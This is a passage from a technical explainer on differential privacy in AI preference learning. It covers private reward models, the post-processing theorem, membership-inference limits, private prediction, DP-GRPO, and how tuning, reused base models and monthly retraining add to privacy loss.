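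Training fewer weights adds less total noise. The noise vector's typical length is s·C/(qn) times the square root of the number of trainable weights. With s = 1, C = 1 and an expected batch size of 64, this is 0.71 for the head and 5 for the LoRA policy. The average clipped gradient has a length of at most about 1 in either case, so the LoRA policy's noise is about five times that maximum.

PrivDPO avoids this problem because it only has to hide one number per record. When the whole record is private, the gradient's direction must be hidden too, which requires adding noise to the gradient for every trainable weight. This applies to both DPO and the reward head, but the reward head has far fewer trainable weights.

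A model can still learn when the noise is longer than the signal. In Zhao and colleagues' private training with verifiable rewards, the noise was eight to nine times as long as the largest possible clipped signal on the two mathematical benchmarks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA at ε = 8. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 2.65 percentage points higher than a control given the same private training without the reward signal. Halving or doubling C made no detectable difference. Noise spread over thousands of random directions mostly misses the useful one, and it partly cancels over many steps. These results are good evidence that private policy updates can work, though they come from a looser budget than the ε of 0.5 to 2 that Cho and Sun tested.

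Research outside preference learning gives mixed support for small heads. In *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning*, Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024) analysed a two-layer linear network without clipping. They showed that training only the head can beat training the whole network when the privacy budget is tight and the frozen features are good. Their bound on the head's loss approaches the error left by freezing the features plus a noise term proportional to the number of weights in the head.

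They also adapted an image model, ResNet-50, from the ImageNet dataset to the smaller CIFAR-10. Training the whole network worked best without privacy. With privacy, training only the head did better than training the whole network, and training the head first and then the whole network did best. But *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search* (2022) cites earlier private experiments in which training all layers did better than training the last layer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and worse only on ImageNet.

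*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) plotted how well language models predicted text against how well privacy attacks on them worked. Training the full network gave the best trade-off, ahead of LoRA and other methods with few trainable weights. This shows that training fewer weights is not an advantage in every task, but the result may not carry over to reward models, because predicting text is harder than choosing between two answers.

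Cho and Sun's advantage therefore most likely comes from the small head on good frozen features, which the reward objective makes possible. A fair test would be to train a reward model and a DPO policy with the same LoRA layers, number of weights and privacy budget, tuning the clipping norm separately for each. Training a linear head on the same records would then show how much of the advantage comes from the head's size. But if the frozen features miss something people care about, the head can't learn it, even with more records or a larger ε.

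### What is private at the end

Training produces a vector of weights θ that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with respect to the preference records. Together with a backbone that does not depend on the records, θ forms the private reward model. The developer may publish these weights, because the guarantee holds even against an attacker who inspects every weight, knows the training algorithm and its settings, and knows or controls every record except the one being protected. The guarantee also covers every intermediate version of θ, because the accounting treats the noisy gradient of each step as public.

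The guarantee does not cover the by-products of training, which have to stay secret. These include the records' features, their individual gradients, the sums before noise is added, the list of which records entered which batch, ordinary logs of the training loss, and the random seeds. Zhao and colleagues warn that recovery files, which let an interrupted run resume, can store the state of the random number generators. Anyone with such a file could reproduce the noise and subtract it.

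## Why the policy and all its answers inherit the guarantee

A developer can publish the private reward model's weights, but most people will only see answers from the policy built on it. The policy's privacy guarantee comes from the post-processing theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

Dwork and Roth's monograph, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, gives the standard proof that post-processing preserves differential privacy. Let M be an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm, and let f be any map, random or not, that takes M's output as input and does not depend on the dataset. Then the algorithm that runs M and applies f to its output is also (ε, δ)-differentially private.

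Suppose first that f involves no randomness. Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible results. Collect every output of M that f sends into S:

T = { r : f(r) ∈ S }.

This set T is the preimage of S. The result f(M(D)) lands in S exactly when M(D) lands in T, so

Pr[ f(M(D)) ∈ S ] = Pr[ M(D) ∈ T ]
≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ T ] + δ
= e^ε · Pr[ f(M(D′)) ∈ S ] + δ.

The inequality is the definition of differential privacy applied to T. The definition covers every set of outputs, so it applies whatever the shape of T.

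For example, let M train the reward model and let f turn it into a policy. Let S contain the policies that give the detailed Parkinson's answer a probability above 50%. T then contains the reward models that f turns into such policies. If training without the engineer's record yields a reward model in T 10% of the time, then at ε = 1 training with the record does so with probability at most about 27% plus δ. The same limit holds for the probability that the policy is in S, because the policy is in S exactly when the reward model is in T.

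Now let f be random, and write it as f(r, U), where U stands for all the random draws that f makes. These draws must be independent of the dataset and of the noise inside M. For any fixed value u, the map f(·, u) is deterministic, so the first half of the proof gives

Pr[ f(M(D), u) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ f(M(D′), u) ∈ S ] + δ.

Averaging both sides over u leaves the constant δ unchanged and gives the same inequality for the random map. The argument requires u to be independent of the noise used in private training. If f reused the random seed from that training, fixing u would also fix the noise, and the inequality for a fixed u could fail.

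Post-processing can lower the privacy loss but never raise it. A policy that ignored the reward model altogether would have ε = 0.

Cho and Sun apply the theorem in their Proposition 6, which states that if the reward-learning algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private, so is their whole procedure, including the final policy or answer. Their one-sentence proof takes M to be the reward training and f to be everything after it. A developer still has to check that f meets the theorem's condition. The reference policy, the parameter η, the number N in best-of-N and any prompts used after reward training are all parts of f, so none of them may depend on the preference records.

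### From reward model to policy

When the answers are few enough to list, Cho and Sun reweight the reference policy exactly. The table shows this for a prompt with three possible answers at η = 1, along with what best-of-N would do with the same rewards.

| Answer | Reference policy | Private reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Exact policy | Best of 2 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
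| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The products in the fourth column add up to Z = 2.79, and dividing each one by Z gives the exact policy. The preference records affect this calculation only through the three rewards.

Suppose that training without the engineer's record had given C a reward of 1.5 instead of 2. The policy would then choose C 41% of the time instead of 53%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is that any set of policies has nearly the same probability of resulting from training whether or not the record is in the data. Because training is random, two particular runs can still produce different policies.

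For a language model, Cho and Sun use best-of-N instead. Its N draws from the reference policy are the randomness U in the proof. In the example, best-of-2 returns C whenever at least one of the two draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Best-of-N differs from the exact policy, but both have the same guarantee because the theorem doesn't require f to approximate anything.

Cho and Sun give a reason to expect the reference policy to supply useful candidates. If every reward lies between −B and B, exact reweighting multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor between e^(−2ηB) and e^(2ηB). In the example, subtracting 1 from all three rewards leaves the policy unchanged and gives B = 1, so the factors must lie between 0.14 and 7.4. They actually range from 0.36 to 2.6. When ηB is moderate, an answer that is likely under the exact policy therefore can't be extremely rare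 under the reference policy. How good best-of-N answers are in practice has to be tested by experiment.

A developer can also train a new policy against the private reward model with an ordinary method such as PPO. The developer takes a public prompt, samples an answer from the current policy, scores it with the private reward model, updates the policy and repeats. None of these steps needs per-record clipping or added noise. Zhao and colleagues likewise treat a policy trained against a private reward model as covered by post-processing. The developer can run any number of steps, or start again with a different learning rate, without using more of the privacy budget. DPO works too, if the private reward model labels pairs of freshly sampled answers to public prompts. However, policy training that uses private prompts reads private data again, so the post-processing theorem no longer covers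 it.

Training a new policy takes more computation at the start, but each later query requires generating only one answer instead of N. Cho and Sun describe the reward model as a buffer between the privacy noise and the policy. The advantage of best-of-N is that the noise can affect only which candidate is chosen, because the reference policy writes them all. Applying DP-SGD to the policy itself perturbs the weights that produce the text, so the answers can be worse than the reference policy's. PPO with a noisy reward model falls somewhere in between, since it adds no noise directly to the policy's weights but trains the policy to produce answers with high noisy scores.

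### Why further questions are free

An attacker can ask thousands of questions, choose each one after reading the earlier answers, and look for traces of the engineer's record. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) covers this case by defining a prediction interface as (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every possible method of choosing questions, the whole sequence of questions and answers is an (ε, δ)-differentially private output.

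A policy derived from a private reward model meets this definition. Let r be the private reward model, V the attacker's random choices, and U₁, U₂, … the fresh random draws used to generate each answer. The conversation then proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker chooses question x₁ using V.
2. The policy returns y₁, which depends on x₁, r and U₁.
3. The attacker chooses x₂ using V, x₁ and y₁.
4. The policy returns y₂, which depends on x₂, r and U₂, and so on.

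Substituting each line into the next shows that the whole transcript is a function of r, V and the U's alone. The random draws are independent of the dataset and of the training noise, so the transcript is the output of a random map applied to r, and the post-processing theorem gives it the (ε, δ) guarantee. This holds for any number of questions, even if the attacker decides when to stop based on the answers.

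The guarantee also holds if the attacker knows both D and D′ in full and chooses questions designed to tell them apart, because D and D′ are fixed in advance and the attacker's method can depend on both. But the attacker can't have another source that reveals which of the two the developer used.

*Submix* (2022), which presents a system for private text prediction, formally states the same result, that a privately trained model gives private predictions for a query sequence of any length.

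The policy's answers all derive from one reward model, whose noise the developer drew once. Sequential composition adds up privacy losses when several algorithms each read the private data, so it does not apply to these answers.

Many answers may still reveal a great deal about the reward model. In the three-answer example, an attacker who asks the same question often enough can estimate the policy's probabilities and, knowing the reference policy, work out the reward gap between C and A:

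log(0.53 / 0.18) − log(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 1.08 + 0.92 = 2.

The attacker could use the public backbone and about 2,000 suitably varied gaps to solve for every weight of a linear head like the one Cho and Sun trained on Gemma. This would not breach privacy either, because the weights were already safe to publish.

### The 73% limit after a million questions

The guarantee for the transcript limits how well any attacker can guess whether the engineer's record was in the data. Suppose the two cases are equally likely beforehand. Let a be the probability that the attacker correctly guesses "present" when the record is present, and b the probability of correctly guessing "absent" when it is absent. Whatever rule the attacker uses, "the attacker guesses present" is an event determined by the transcript and the attacker's own random choices, so differential privacy gives

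a ≤ e^ε · (1 − b) + δ.

Swapping the roles of the datasets gives

b ≤ e^ε · (1 − a) + δ.

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives a limit on the attacker's overall accuracy:

(a + b) / 2 ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1).

*Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) calls this the tightest earlier limit on accuracy that its authors knew of. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the limit is 73.1%, of which δ contributes less than 0.0001 percentage points. It stays the same however many questions the policy answers. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) also uses Bayes' rule to reach 73%, but it relies on the inexact shorthand that the ε-limit holds with probability 1 − δ.

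An attacker's accuracy may well rise with more questions, but the guaranteed upper limit on that accuracy stays the same. One answer will usually reveal almost nothing, while a million may reveal nearly as much as the weights would.

The same reasoning covers verbatim leaks. Suppose the policy could never print a certain sentence from the engineer's prompt if the record were absent from the data. With the record present, the probability that the sentence appears anywhere in the transcript is at most δ. At δ = 10⁻⁶, that is at most one in a million for all the questions together.

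### Sampling as a privacy mechanism

Other methods leave training unchanged and make each answer private when it is released. Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) showed in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that the closed-form policy can do this. They fit the reward model without noise and rely on the randomness of the sampled answer for privacy. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who developed AUP-RLHF.)

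Their starting point is the exponential mechanism, a standard tool that picks an option with probability proportional to exp( εu / (2Δ) ). Here u is the option's score and Δ is the most that one record can change any score. The KL-regularised policy has the same form, except that it also multiplies by the reference policy. If one record changes each reward by at most Δ, it changes each exp(ηr) by a factor of at most e^(ηΔ), and it changes Z by at most the same factor. The probability of any answer therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2ηΔ), so one sampled answer satisfies differential privacy with

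ε = 2ηΔ and δ = 0.

The formulas here follow Cho and Sun, who write 1/η where Zhang and colleagues write η. With η = 1 and Δ = 0.005, each answer has ε = 0.01. In the three-answer example, a record might raise A's reward by 0.005 and lower the other two by 0.005. A's probability would then rise from 17.90% to 18.05%, a factor of 1.008, which is within the limit of e^0.01 ≈ 1.010.

For RLHF, the main theorem of Zhang and colleagues protects only the labels. It assumes a linear reward with d features and weights of length at most B, and gives each answer

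ε = η · (2 + 2e^(2B)) · k · d / n,

where k is smaller the more evenly the n records cover the feature space. With η = 1, B = 1, k = 1 and 100 features, about 168,000 records bring ε down to 0.01. With B = 3 it takes about 8.1 million. Coverage depends on the prompts and answers, which label privacy treats as public, so a developer can check it openly. If the whole record is private, the coverage is itself private information.

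Because the method adds no noise to training, the policy is exactly as good as it would be without privacy. But the guarantee covers only a single sampled answer. For repeated samples, Zhang and colleagues use composition, and the privacy loss grows with every answer. The last column of the table uses advanced composition, a rule that gives slower growth but allows a small extra δ, here 10⁻⁶.

| Answers | Private reward model, ε = 1 | ε = 0.01 per answer, simple addition | ε = 0.01 per answer, advanced composition |
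|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 153 |

If privacy losses are simply added, the two approaches use the same privacy budget at 100 answers. Under advanced composition, they do so at about 337. A popular chatbot would exceed both numbers within seconds.

KL-regularised sampling also requires the developer to keep more hidden. As Zhao and colleagues note, it protects a sampled action but not released weights. Displaying the policy's exact probabilities would break the guarantee too, because they are a noiseless function of a reward model that is not private. With a private reward model, the developer can publish both the weights and the probabilities.

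Approximation is a further difficulty for language models. Zhang and colleagues show that if an approximate policy's log-probability differs from the exact one by at most ε̂ for every answer, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2ε̂. An ε̂ of 0.05 would raise an ε of 0.01 to 0.11 per answer, and the total would pass 1 at the tenth answer. Checking ε̂ for a real language model would mean comparing the two policies on every possible string of text. Under post-processing, a poor approximation may make the answers worse but does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

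### Private prediction

Dwork and Feldman studied how to protect predictions when users never see the model. Their baseline method splits the records into separate groups and trains an ordinary model on each. For every query, the models vote, and the system adds randomness to the result. Each record affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote per query.

Making one private prediction can take far less data than training a model privately. For example, when learning an unknown cut-off among N ordered values, private training with δ = 0 needs a number of examples that grows with log N. Dwork and Feldman found an algorithm, more refined than voting, that makes one private prediction with a number of examples that does not depend on N.

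The advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, tested a soft vote that returns each answer with probability proportional to exp(β × votes). To keep Q predictions within a total budget of ε, β has to shrink in proportion to 1/Q. They set β = ε/Q, but one record can switch a vote from one answer to the other, which changes the odds by a factor of e^(2β), so the safe value is β = ε/(2Q).

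Suppose 200 of 256 models vote for one answer and 56 for another. With a total privacy budget of ε = 1, a system that makes a single prediction returns the majority answer almost every time. If the same budget must cover 100 predictions, each prediction returns the majority answer 67% of the time. If it must cover 1,000, that falls to 52%.

Van der Maaten and Hannun compared the soft vote with private training on image classification at ε = 1.

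- On handwritten digits with δ = 0, voting was more accurate for up to about 80 predictions. After that, a private training method that adds noise to the loss function did better.
- On the same digits with δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD and the noisy-loss method were at least as good as voting for any number of predictions.
- On CIFAR-10 with δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD overtook voting after about 5 predictions.

Voting did relatively well with small training sets. Van der Maaten and Hannun suspected that private prediction did worse mainly because of crude accounting, so better accounting might move the crossover points. The classifiers were small. Even the best private CIFAR-10 model at ε = 5 was at least 30% less accurate than the non-private one. *How to DP-fy ML* draws on this study in advising that private training often gives the better trade-off for many queries or large datasets.

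Language models use up a prediction budget much faster than classifiers, because each token they generate is a separate release. At ε = 0.01 per token, with the losses simply added, the total reaches 1 after 100 tokens, a third of the way through a 300-token answer. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced PMixED, which trains several models on private text and pulls each one's next-token probabilities towards those of a public model before averaging them. The more tokens the budget has to cover, the closer PMixED must pull them to the public model's probabilities, until the private training has little effect on the output.

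*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) measured this decline with GPT-2-small on Wikipedia text. PMixED kept at most 56% of the benefit of private data, and only 1–3% once the budget had to cover a million tokens. The paper's own method kept 98%, from a hundred tokens to a million. It trains 128 models, each on half of the records, and adds noise only where their next-token predictions differ.

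That method, however, guarantees PAC privacy, which limits what an attacker can infer on average over a random choice of which of the 128 models is the real one, whereas differential privacy holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Its guarantee also weakens slightly with each token. At the setting that Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani highlight, an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a record was used is at most 51.08% after a million tokens. By the same formula, that limit would pass 73% after about 480 million tokens, or 1.6 million answers of 300 tokens each.

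The method also does not stop verbatim leaks. When Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced some of the models to memorise a test sentence, the system printed it equally often whether or not the real model was one of those that had memorised it. An attacker could not tell which model was real but could still read the sentence.

### When to pay per answer

Private training protects against an attacker who holds the model's weights. Advocates of private prediction argue that this protection is unnecessary for a commercial model, because its users see only answers. The argument is good when there are few queries, but weaker for a heavily used policy with a linear reward head, since enough answers can reveal the head's weights.

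Spending the privacy budget separately on each answer makes sense when the number of answers is small and known in advance. For example, a hospital choosing among three treatments from a few hundred sensitive comparisons might get a better recommendation from a noisy vote than from a reward model trained under heavy noise. KL-regularised sampling is an option if the answers can be listed, one record can change the rewards only slightly, and label privacy is enough. Private prediction is also useful for models that are hard to train privately, because voting uses only their outputs.

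For a chatbot, or for any model whose weights the developer wants to release, spending the privacy budget once, during preference learning, is the better choice. When a per-answer budget runs out, the service has to stop or fall back on a public model, and a determined user could exhaust the budget.

### What free questions leave out

The guarantee covers the people whose records trained the reward model, not the people who later use the policy. If the engineer asks the finished policy about a new symptom, the developer receives that prompt in full, and differential privacy doesn't limit who reads it or how long it stays in a log. If the developer later turns the conversation into a preference record and trains a new reward model, that training needs its own budget, which adds to the first for anyone with records in both rounds.

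The theorem also does not guarantee good answers, since it holds even for a reward model that is pure noise. Asking more questions does not average the noise out, because every answer comes from the same noisy reward model. If the noise made that model undervalue warnings about impulse-control problems, the policy would tend to leave them out for every patient who asked. A developer who spots the error can correct it with public data without using more of the privacy budget, but going back to the private records would use more of it.

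## When the guarantee does not carry over to the policy

The post-processing theorem covers a policy only if everything after reward training is independent of the private records. Developers can break this condition in ordinary engineering work when they train the policy on private prompts, start from a model that has already seen the data, tune settings on private records, retrain every month, or use software that measures privacy loss under a different definition. Most of these breaches have a known effect on the privacy guarantee and can be repaired.

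### Policy training on private prompts

Training the policy on public prompts causes no further privacy loss. But a developer who wants better answers to questions like the engineer's may have only private prompts to train on.

Wu and colleagues built an early pipeline for this case, with DP-SGD in all three stages. They fine-tuned a language model on prompts with reference answers, trained a reward model on preference records, and trained the policy with PPO on prompts alone. To summarise Reddit posts, they used datasets of 100,000, 179,000 and 200,000 entries for the three stages.

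The reward model needs private training even when the PPO stage adds noise, because that noise is only large enough to hide one prompt's clipped gradient. Through a non-private reward model, a single preference record can change the score of every answer and therefore every gradient in every batch. With 64 prompts in a batch, the sum of the clipped gradients could change by up to 128C instead of C. At a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a change of that size gives ε ≈ 8,700 for a single step.

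Random sampling of prompts doesn't help either, because the preference record affects training whichever prompts enter the batch. Training the reward model privately solves both problems, since PPO can then use it as a public model. Wu and colleagues left open whether another method would also work.

Wu and colleagues also had to change PPO. One widely used software library makes four passes over each batch of answers by default, but the standard accounting for DP-SGD assumes a fresh random batch for every update. They therefore made only one pass over each batch and used larger batches.

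In one experiment, the model had to complete IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A public sentiment classifier supplied the rewards, so only the fine-tuning and PPO stages had to be private. The average reward of GPT-2 Large was −0.24 before training, 0.71 at ε = 1, 3.20 at ε = 4 and 3.32 without privacy. The smaller GPT-2 Medium reached 2.39 at ε = 1, and Wu and colleagues suspect the larger model did badly there because they had tuned its settings at ε = 4. The experiment shows that noisy PPO can learn from a clean reward, but it doesn't test it with a noisy reward model.

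### A ledger for one dataset

Suppose a developer has 32,000 preference records and considers also training the policy on the prompts from those records. The table gives the total privacy loss under basic composition.

| Plan | Reward stage | Policy stage | Total ε per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompts for the policy | 32,000 records, ε = 1 | No private data | 1 |
| All records in both stages | 32,000 records, ε = 1 | 32,000 records, ε = 1 | 2 |
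| Split the budget | 32,000 records, ε = 0.5 | 32,000 records, ε = 0.5 | 1 |
| Split the records | 16,000 records, ε = 1 | 16,000 records, ε = 1 | 1 |

Splitting the records keeps the total privacy loss at 1 by parallel composition, because a record in the half used to train the reward model affects the policy only through that private model. A person with records in both halves still has a total privacy loss of 2.

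If each stage releases a single average with Gaussian noise, splitting the budget works better than splitting the records. Splitting the records doubles the noise in each average because each stage has half as many records. Splitting the budget raises the noise by only 41% if the developer composes the two releases exactly, which allows about ε = 0.68 per stage instead of 0.5. It also lets both stages use all 32,000 records, so sampling error is smaller.

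Wu and colleagues nevertheless split the records because it was simpler. Cho and Sun also split the records in the two-stage method they compare with their own design, so a version that splits the budget instead might be a stronger baseline than the one they tested.

Zhao and colleagues describe another option from earlier work, in which a developer trains a text generator privately on the real prompts, samples synthetic prompts from it, and runs ordinary preference learning on those. Training the generator uses privacy budget, but the developer can then use the synthetic prompts as often as needed.

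### Private problems with a public verifier

DP-GRPO, Zhao and colleagues' method for confidential problems, uses a public verifier (the program that checks answers). It has no reward model to train privately, so the whole privacy budget goes to training the policy.

The method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each sampled problem, the model writes eight answers, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so one answer's reward affects the gradients of all eight. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.62 and each wrong one −0.54. If a third answer had also been correct, the advantages would be 1.21 and −0.72.

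DP-GRPO combines the gradients from a problem's eight answers into one, clips the result to length C, and adds noise to the sum over problems. Removing a problem then changes the sum by at most C, however many answers the model writes. If each answer's gradient were clipped separately, the sum could change by up to 8C. The bound of C holds only if GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards within each problem's own group, because normalising rewards across the batch would let one problem change the gradients of others.

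Besides MATH, Zhao and colleagues trained their model at ε = 8 on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA).

| Benchmark | Before training | DP-GRPO | Share of the non-private gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.1% | 51.6% | 85% |
| GSM8K | 70.7% | 74.3% | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.7% | 71.5% | 45% |

On the two mathematical benchmarks, DP-GRPO scored 2.3 to 3.8 percentage points higher than private fine-tuning on worked solutions or on the model's own correct answers. On CommonsenseQA, private fine-tuning on the correct answer letters did as well as DP-GRPO. Tightening the budget to ε = 1 lowered the MATH score by 0.57 points, though the drop could plausibly be as large as 1.2 points.

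About half of the gain on MATH came from formatting. The main scorer accepted only boxed answers. When Zhao and colleagues also accepted unboxed answers, the gain fell from 2.5 points to 1.3, and nearly all of it came from 668 problems for which the original model had given no boxed answer. The GSM8K result is better evidence of improved problem-solving because its scorer accepted unboxed numbers.

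DP-GRPO's privacy budget covers one training run, and another run on the same problems adds to the privacy loss. A developer who has a reward model trained with differential privacy can retrain the policy on public prompts without further privacy loss.

### What the reference policy has already seen

Best-of-N returns text written by the reference policy. Suppose a developer made that policy by ordinary fine-tuning on last year's chat logs, which included the engineer's question about Parkinson's drugs. The policy may have memorised the question, and noise in the reward model can't remove it. If one answer in a thousand repeats a memorised sentence, a set of 32 candidates includes that sentence about 3% of the time. The reward model may then select the answer that contains it.

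The reward model's own guarantee can also fail. Cho and Sun use one model, Gemma-2B-IT, both as the reference policy and as the frozen backbone that supplies the features. If a developer had trained the backbone on the engineer's record, that record could have changed the features of every other record, and therefore every gradient in the private stage. DP-SGD adds only enough noise to hide a change in one gradient, so the reward head's weights would no longer be safe to publish.

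One fix is to fine-tune the reference policy with differential privacy and add its budget to the reward model's. If ε = 1 for each, the total is 2. Another fix is to fine-tune the reference policy on different people's data. A developer can also choose a model whose training ended before the private conversations took place. Its training data can't include the engineer's question, but it may include an old forum post in which the engineer mentioned the diagnosis.

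Developers rarely know everything in a base model's pretraining data. If the data include a public copy of the engineer's question, the formal guarantee still holds for the copy in the preference dataset, because the calculation treats the base model as fixed. Zhao and colleagues state that their bound does not cover what the base model had already learned about a prompt. The engineer's privacy would still suffer if the policy repeated the question. Adding noise during preference learning doesn't help, so the only remedies are to find the overlap or to use another base model.

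Overlap between a model's training data and the preference data can also inflate experimental results. Cho and Sun tested their design on Anthropic-HH, which appeared in 2022, with a Gemma model from 2024. If Gemma's training data included those dialogues, its features might suit them better than they would suit truly private conversations, and the reported accuracy at small ε would be too optimistic.

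### Settings chosen on private data

If someone chooses the learning rate, the clipping norm, the number of training steps, η or N by looking at results on private records, the choice itself reveals something about those records.

For an example in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a classifier without privacy on 40 points, varying a setting that controls how heavily training penalises misclassified points. Raising the setting reduced accuracy. After they added eight outliers, accuracy was highest with the setting at about 8. An observer could therefore tell from the chosen value whether the data included the outliers.

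Making every trial run private limits this leak, but the privacy loss still adds up across runs. Suppose a developer trains m reward models, each at the same ε, and publishes the best one. The total privacy loss can be as high as mε, so ten runs at ε = 1 can bring it to 10. If the developer instead draws the number of runs at random and uses a randomly chosen setting for each, the total can be as low as 2ε, however many runs the draw produces.

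A short calculation for δ = 0 shows why. Let y be a possible winning model. Let p be the probability that a single run produces y, and u the probability that a single run scores lower than y. Ignoring ties, if there are K runs, any of them can produce the winner and the other K − 1 must score lower. Therefore

Pr[ y wins ] = p · E[ K · u^(K−1) ].

One record can change p by a factor of at most e^ε. If K is always m, the expectation equals m · u^(m−1). The record can also change u by a factor of up to e^ε, which changes the expectation by a factor of up to e^((m−1)ε). Multiplying this by the factor for p gives e^(mε).

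Now let K equal k with probability proportional to (1 − γ)^k / k, for some γ between 0 and 1. The division by k cancels the factor K in the expectation, and summing the remaining geometric series gives

E[ K · u^(K−1) ] ∝ 1 / ( γ + (1 − γ) · t ), where t = 1 − u.

Here t is the probability that a single run scores at least as high as y. One record can change t, and therefore the whole fraction, by a factor of at most e^ε. Including the factor from p, the total change is at most a factor of e^(2ε).

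According to *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), Liu and Talwar had earlier reached 3ε with another distribution for K, and had shown that any method that is even weakly useful must have a privacy loss of roughly 2ε. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) examined whether the proved bounds overstate the privacy loss, since the developer reveals only the best run, and found a case in which the true loss was almost as high as the bound.

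Random stopping can leave the developer with only one run. With γ = 0.01, the average number of runs is 21.5, but the chance of only one is also 21.5%. After a single run, the developer would have to accept one randomly chosen setting, since starting again would use more of the privacy budget. Papernot and Steinke found this an obstacle in their experiments, and a Poisson-distributed number of runs worked better when they tuned a learning rate for DP-SGD on handwritten digits.

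For realistic training with δ above zero, they warn that tuning may double or even triple ε.

Ghazi and colleagues extended private tuning to the choice of ε. Their algorithm can try reward models with different budgets and select one that is accurate enough. The ε of the whole procedure is about twice that of the selected model, even if the algorithm also tried models with larger budgets. For example, if it tried models trained at ε = 0.5, 1 and 2 and selected the one trained at 0.5, the total ε would be about 1.

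*DC-SGD* (2025) observes that most existing work ignores the privacy cost of hyperparameter tuning, so published values of ε usually exclude it. Zhao and colleagues disclose that their ε = 8 excludes the pilot runs they used to choose settings, although those runs used the same training problems.

Some ways of choosing hyperparameters use less of the privacy budget. *How to DP-fy ML* points out that default settings use none of it if nobody used private data to choose them. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) sets the learning rate during training from noisy measurements of the loss, which use about 1% of the budget.

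Cho and Sun's design also reduces the amount of private tuning needed. After reward training, a developer can choose η, N and any PPO settings using the private reward model and public prompts, without using more of the privacy budget. Only the settings for reward training may need the private records. However, the reward model alone is a poor basis for choosing N, because the highest score among N candidates can only go up as N grows. The developer needs a separate measure of quality, such as a set of public comparisons.

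### Published scores and extra models

Publishing a test score also releases private data if the test records are private. Cho and Sun tested their reward model on 8,000 held-out records, so replacing one of them changes the accuracy by at most 0.0125 percentage points. Adding Laplace noise with an average size of 0.125 points would protect the test records with ε = 0.1 and barely affect the published result. The test and training records are separate, so the two budgets are not added together for any one record.

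Wu and colleagues scored their private summarisation policies with a reward model that they had trained without privacy. They argue that this breaks no guarantee because they used that reward model only for testing. This is correct for the policies' weights, but the published average scores still depend on the preference records, with no noise added. If a developer used those scores to choose which policy to release, that choice would also depend on the records.

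Privacy loss also accumulates when several models trained on the same records are published. Cho and Sun trained reward models at ε = 0.5, 1 and 2, with three random seeds each. If a company did the same with private records and published all nine models, the privacy loss for a single record could reach ε = 10.5 by basic composition. Publishing only one model would not fully solve the problem if the company had used private test results to choose it.

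### Retraining on new conversations

Differential privacy is defined for a dataset that is fixed before training, but a chatbot's developer keeps collecting conversations. Suppose the developer trains a new reward model every month on all the records so far, each time with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. After a year, twelve training runs have used each record from January, and basic composition gives ε = 12. If each run had the privacy loss of a single release with Gaussian noise, exact composition would give ε of about 4.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Even then, an observer who started at even odds could become 98% certain that the record was in the data.

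Training each month on only the new records keeps the privacy loss at ε = 1 per record. But if the engineer asks a question every month, the total privacy loss across the engineer's twelve records is the same as for the January record above. Changing the training schedule can't fix this, so to protect people, the developer has to limit how many runs each person's data enter or set a lifetime budget for each person. For a total of ε = 1 over twelve runs, each run could have about ε = 0.26 under the same Gaussian assumption, or 0.083 under basic composition.

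New records may also depend on old ones. The engineer's January record influences the February policy, the policy's answers influence what other people ask, and their questions may become training data in March. If other people learn about the January record only through the private policy, their reactions are post-processing and add no privacy loss for that record. Using the January record again in the March training run does add privacy loss.

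Wu and colleagues list the online setting, in which training continues as feedback arrives, as future work. Developers can already calculate the privacy loss from repeated private training, but they have to track it for each person across all releases. Resetting the total to zero with each new model would hide most of the loss.

### Batches and neighbours in the software

DP-SGD's usual accounting assumes Poisson sampling, but many training programs shuffle the dataset and split it into equal batches. With 32,000 records and batches of 64, a shuffled record enters exactly one of the 500 batches in each pass. Under Poisson sampling, it has a 37% chance of entering none of them. The calculation of ε relies on this uncertainty, so the result doesn't automatically apply to shuffled batches.

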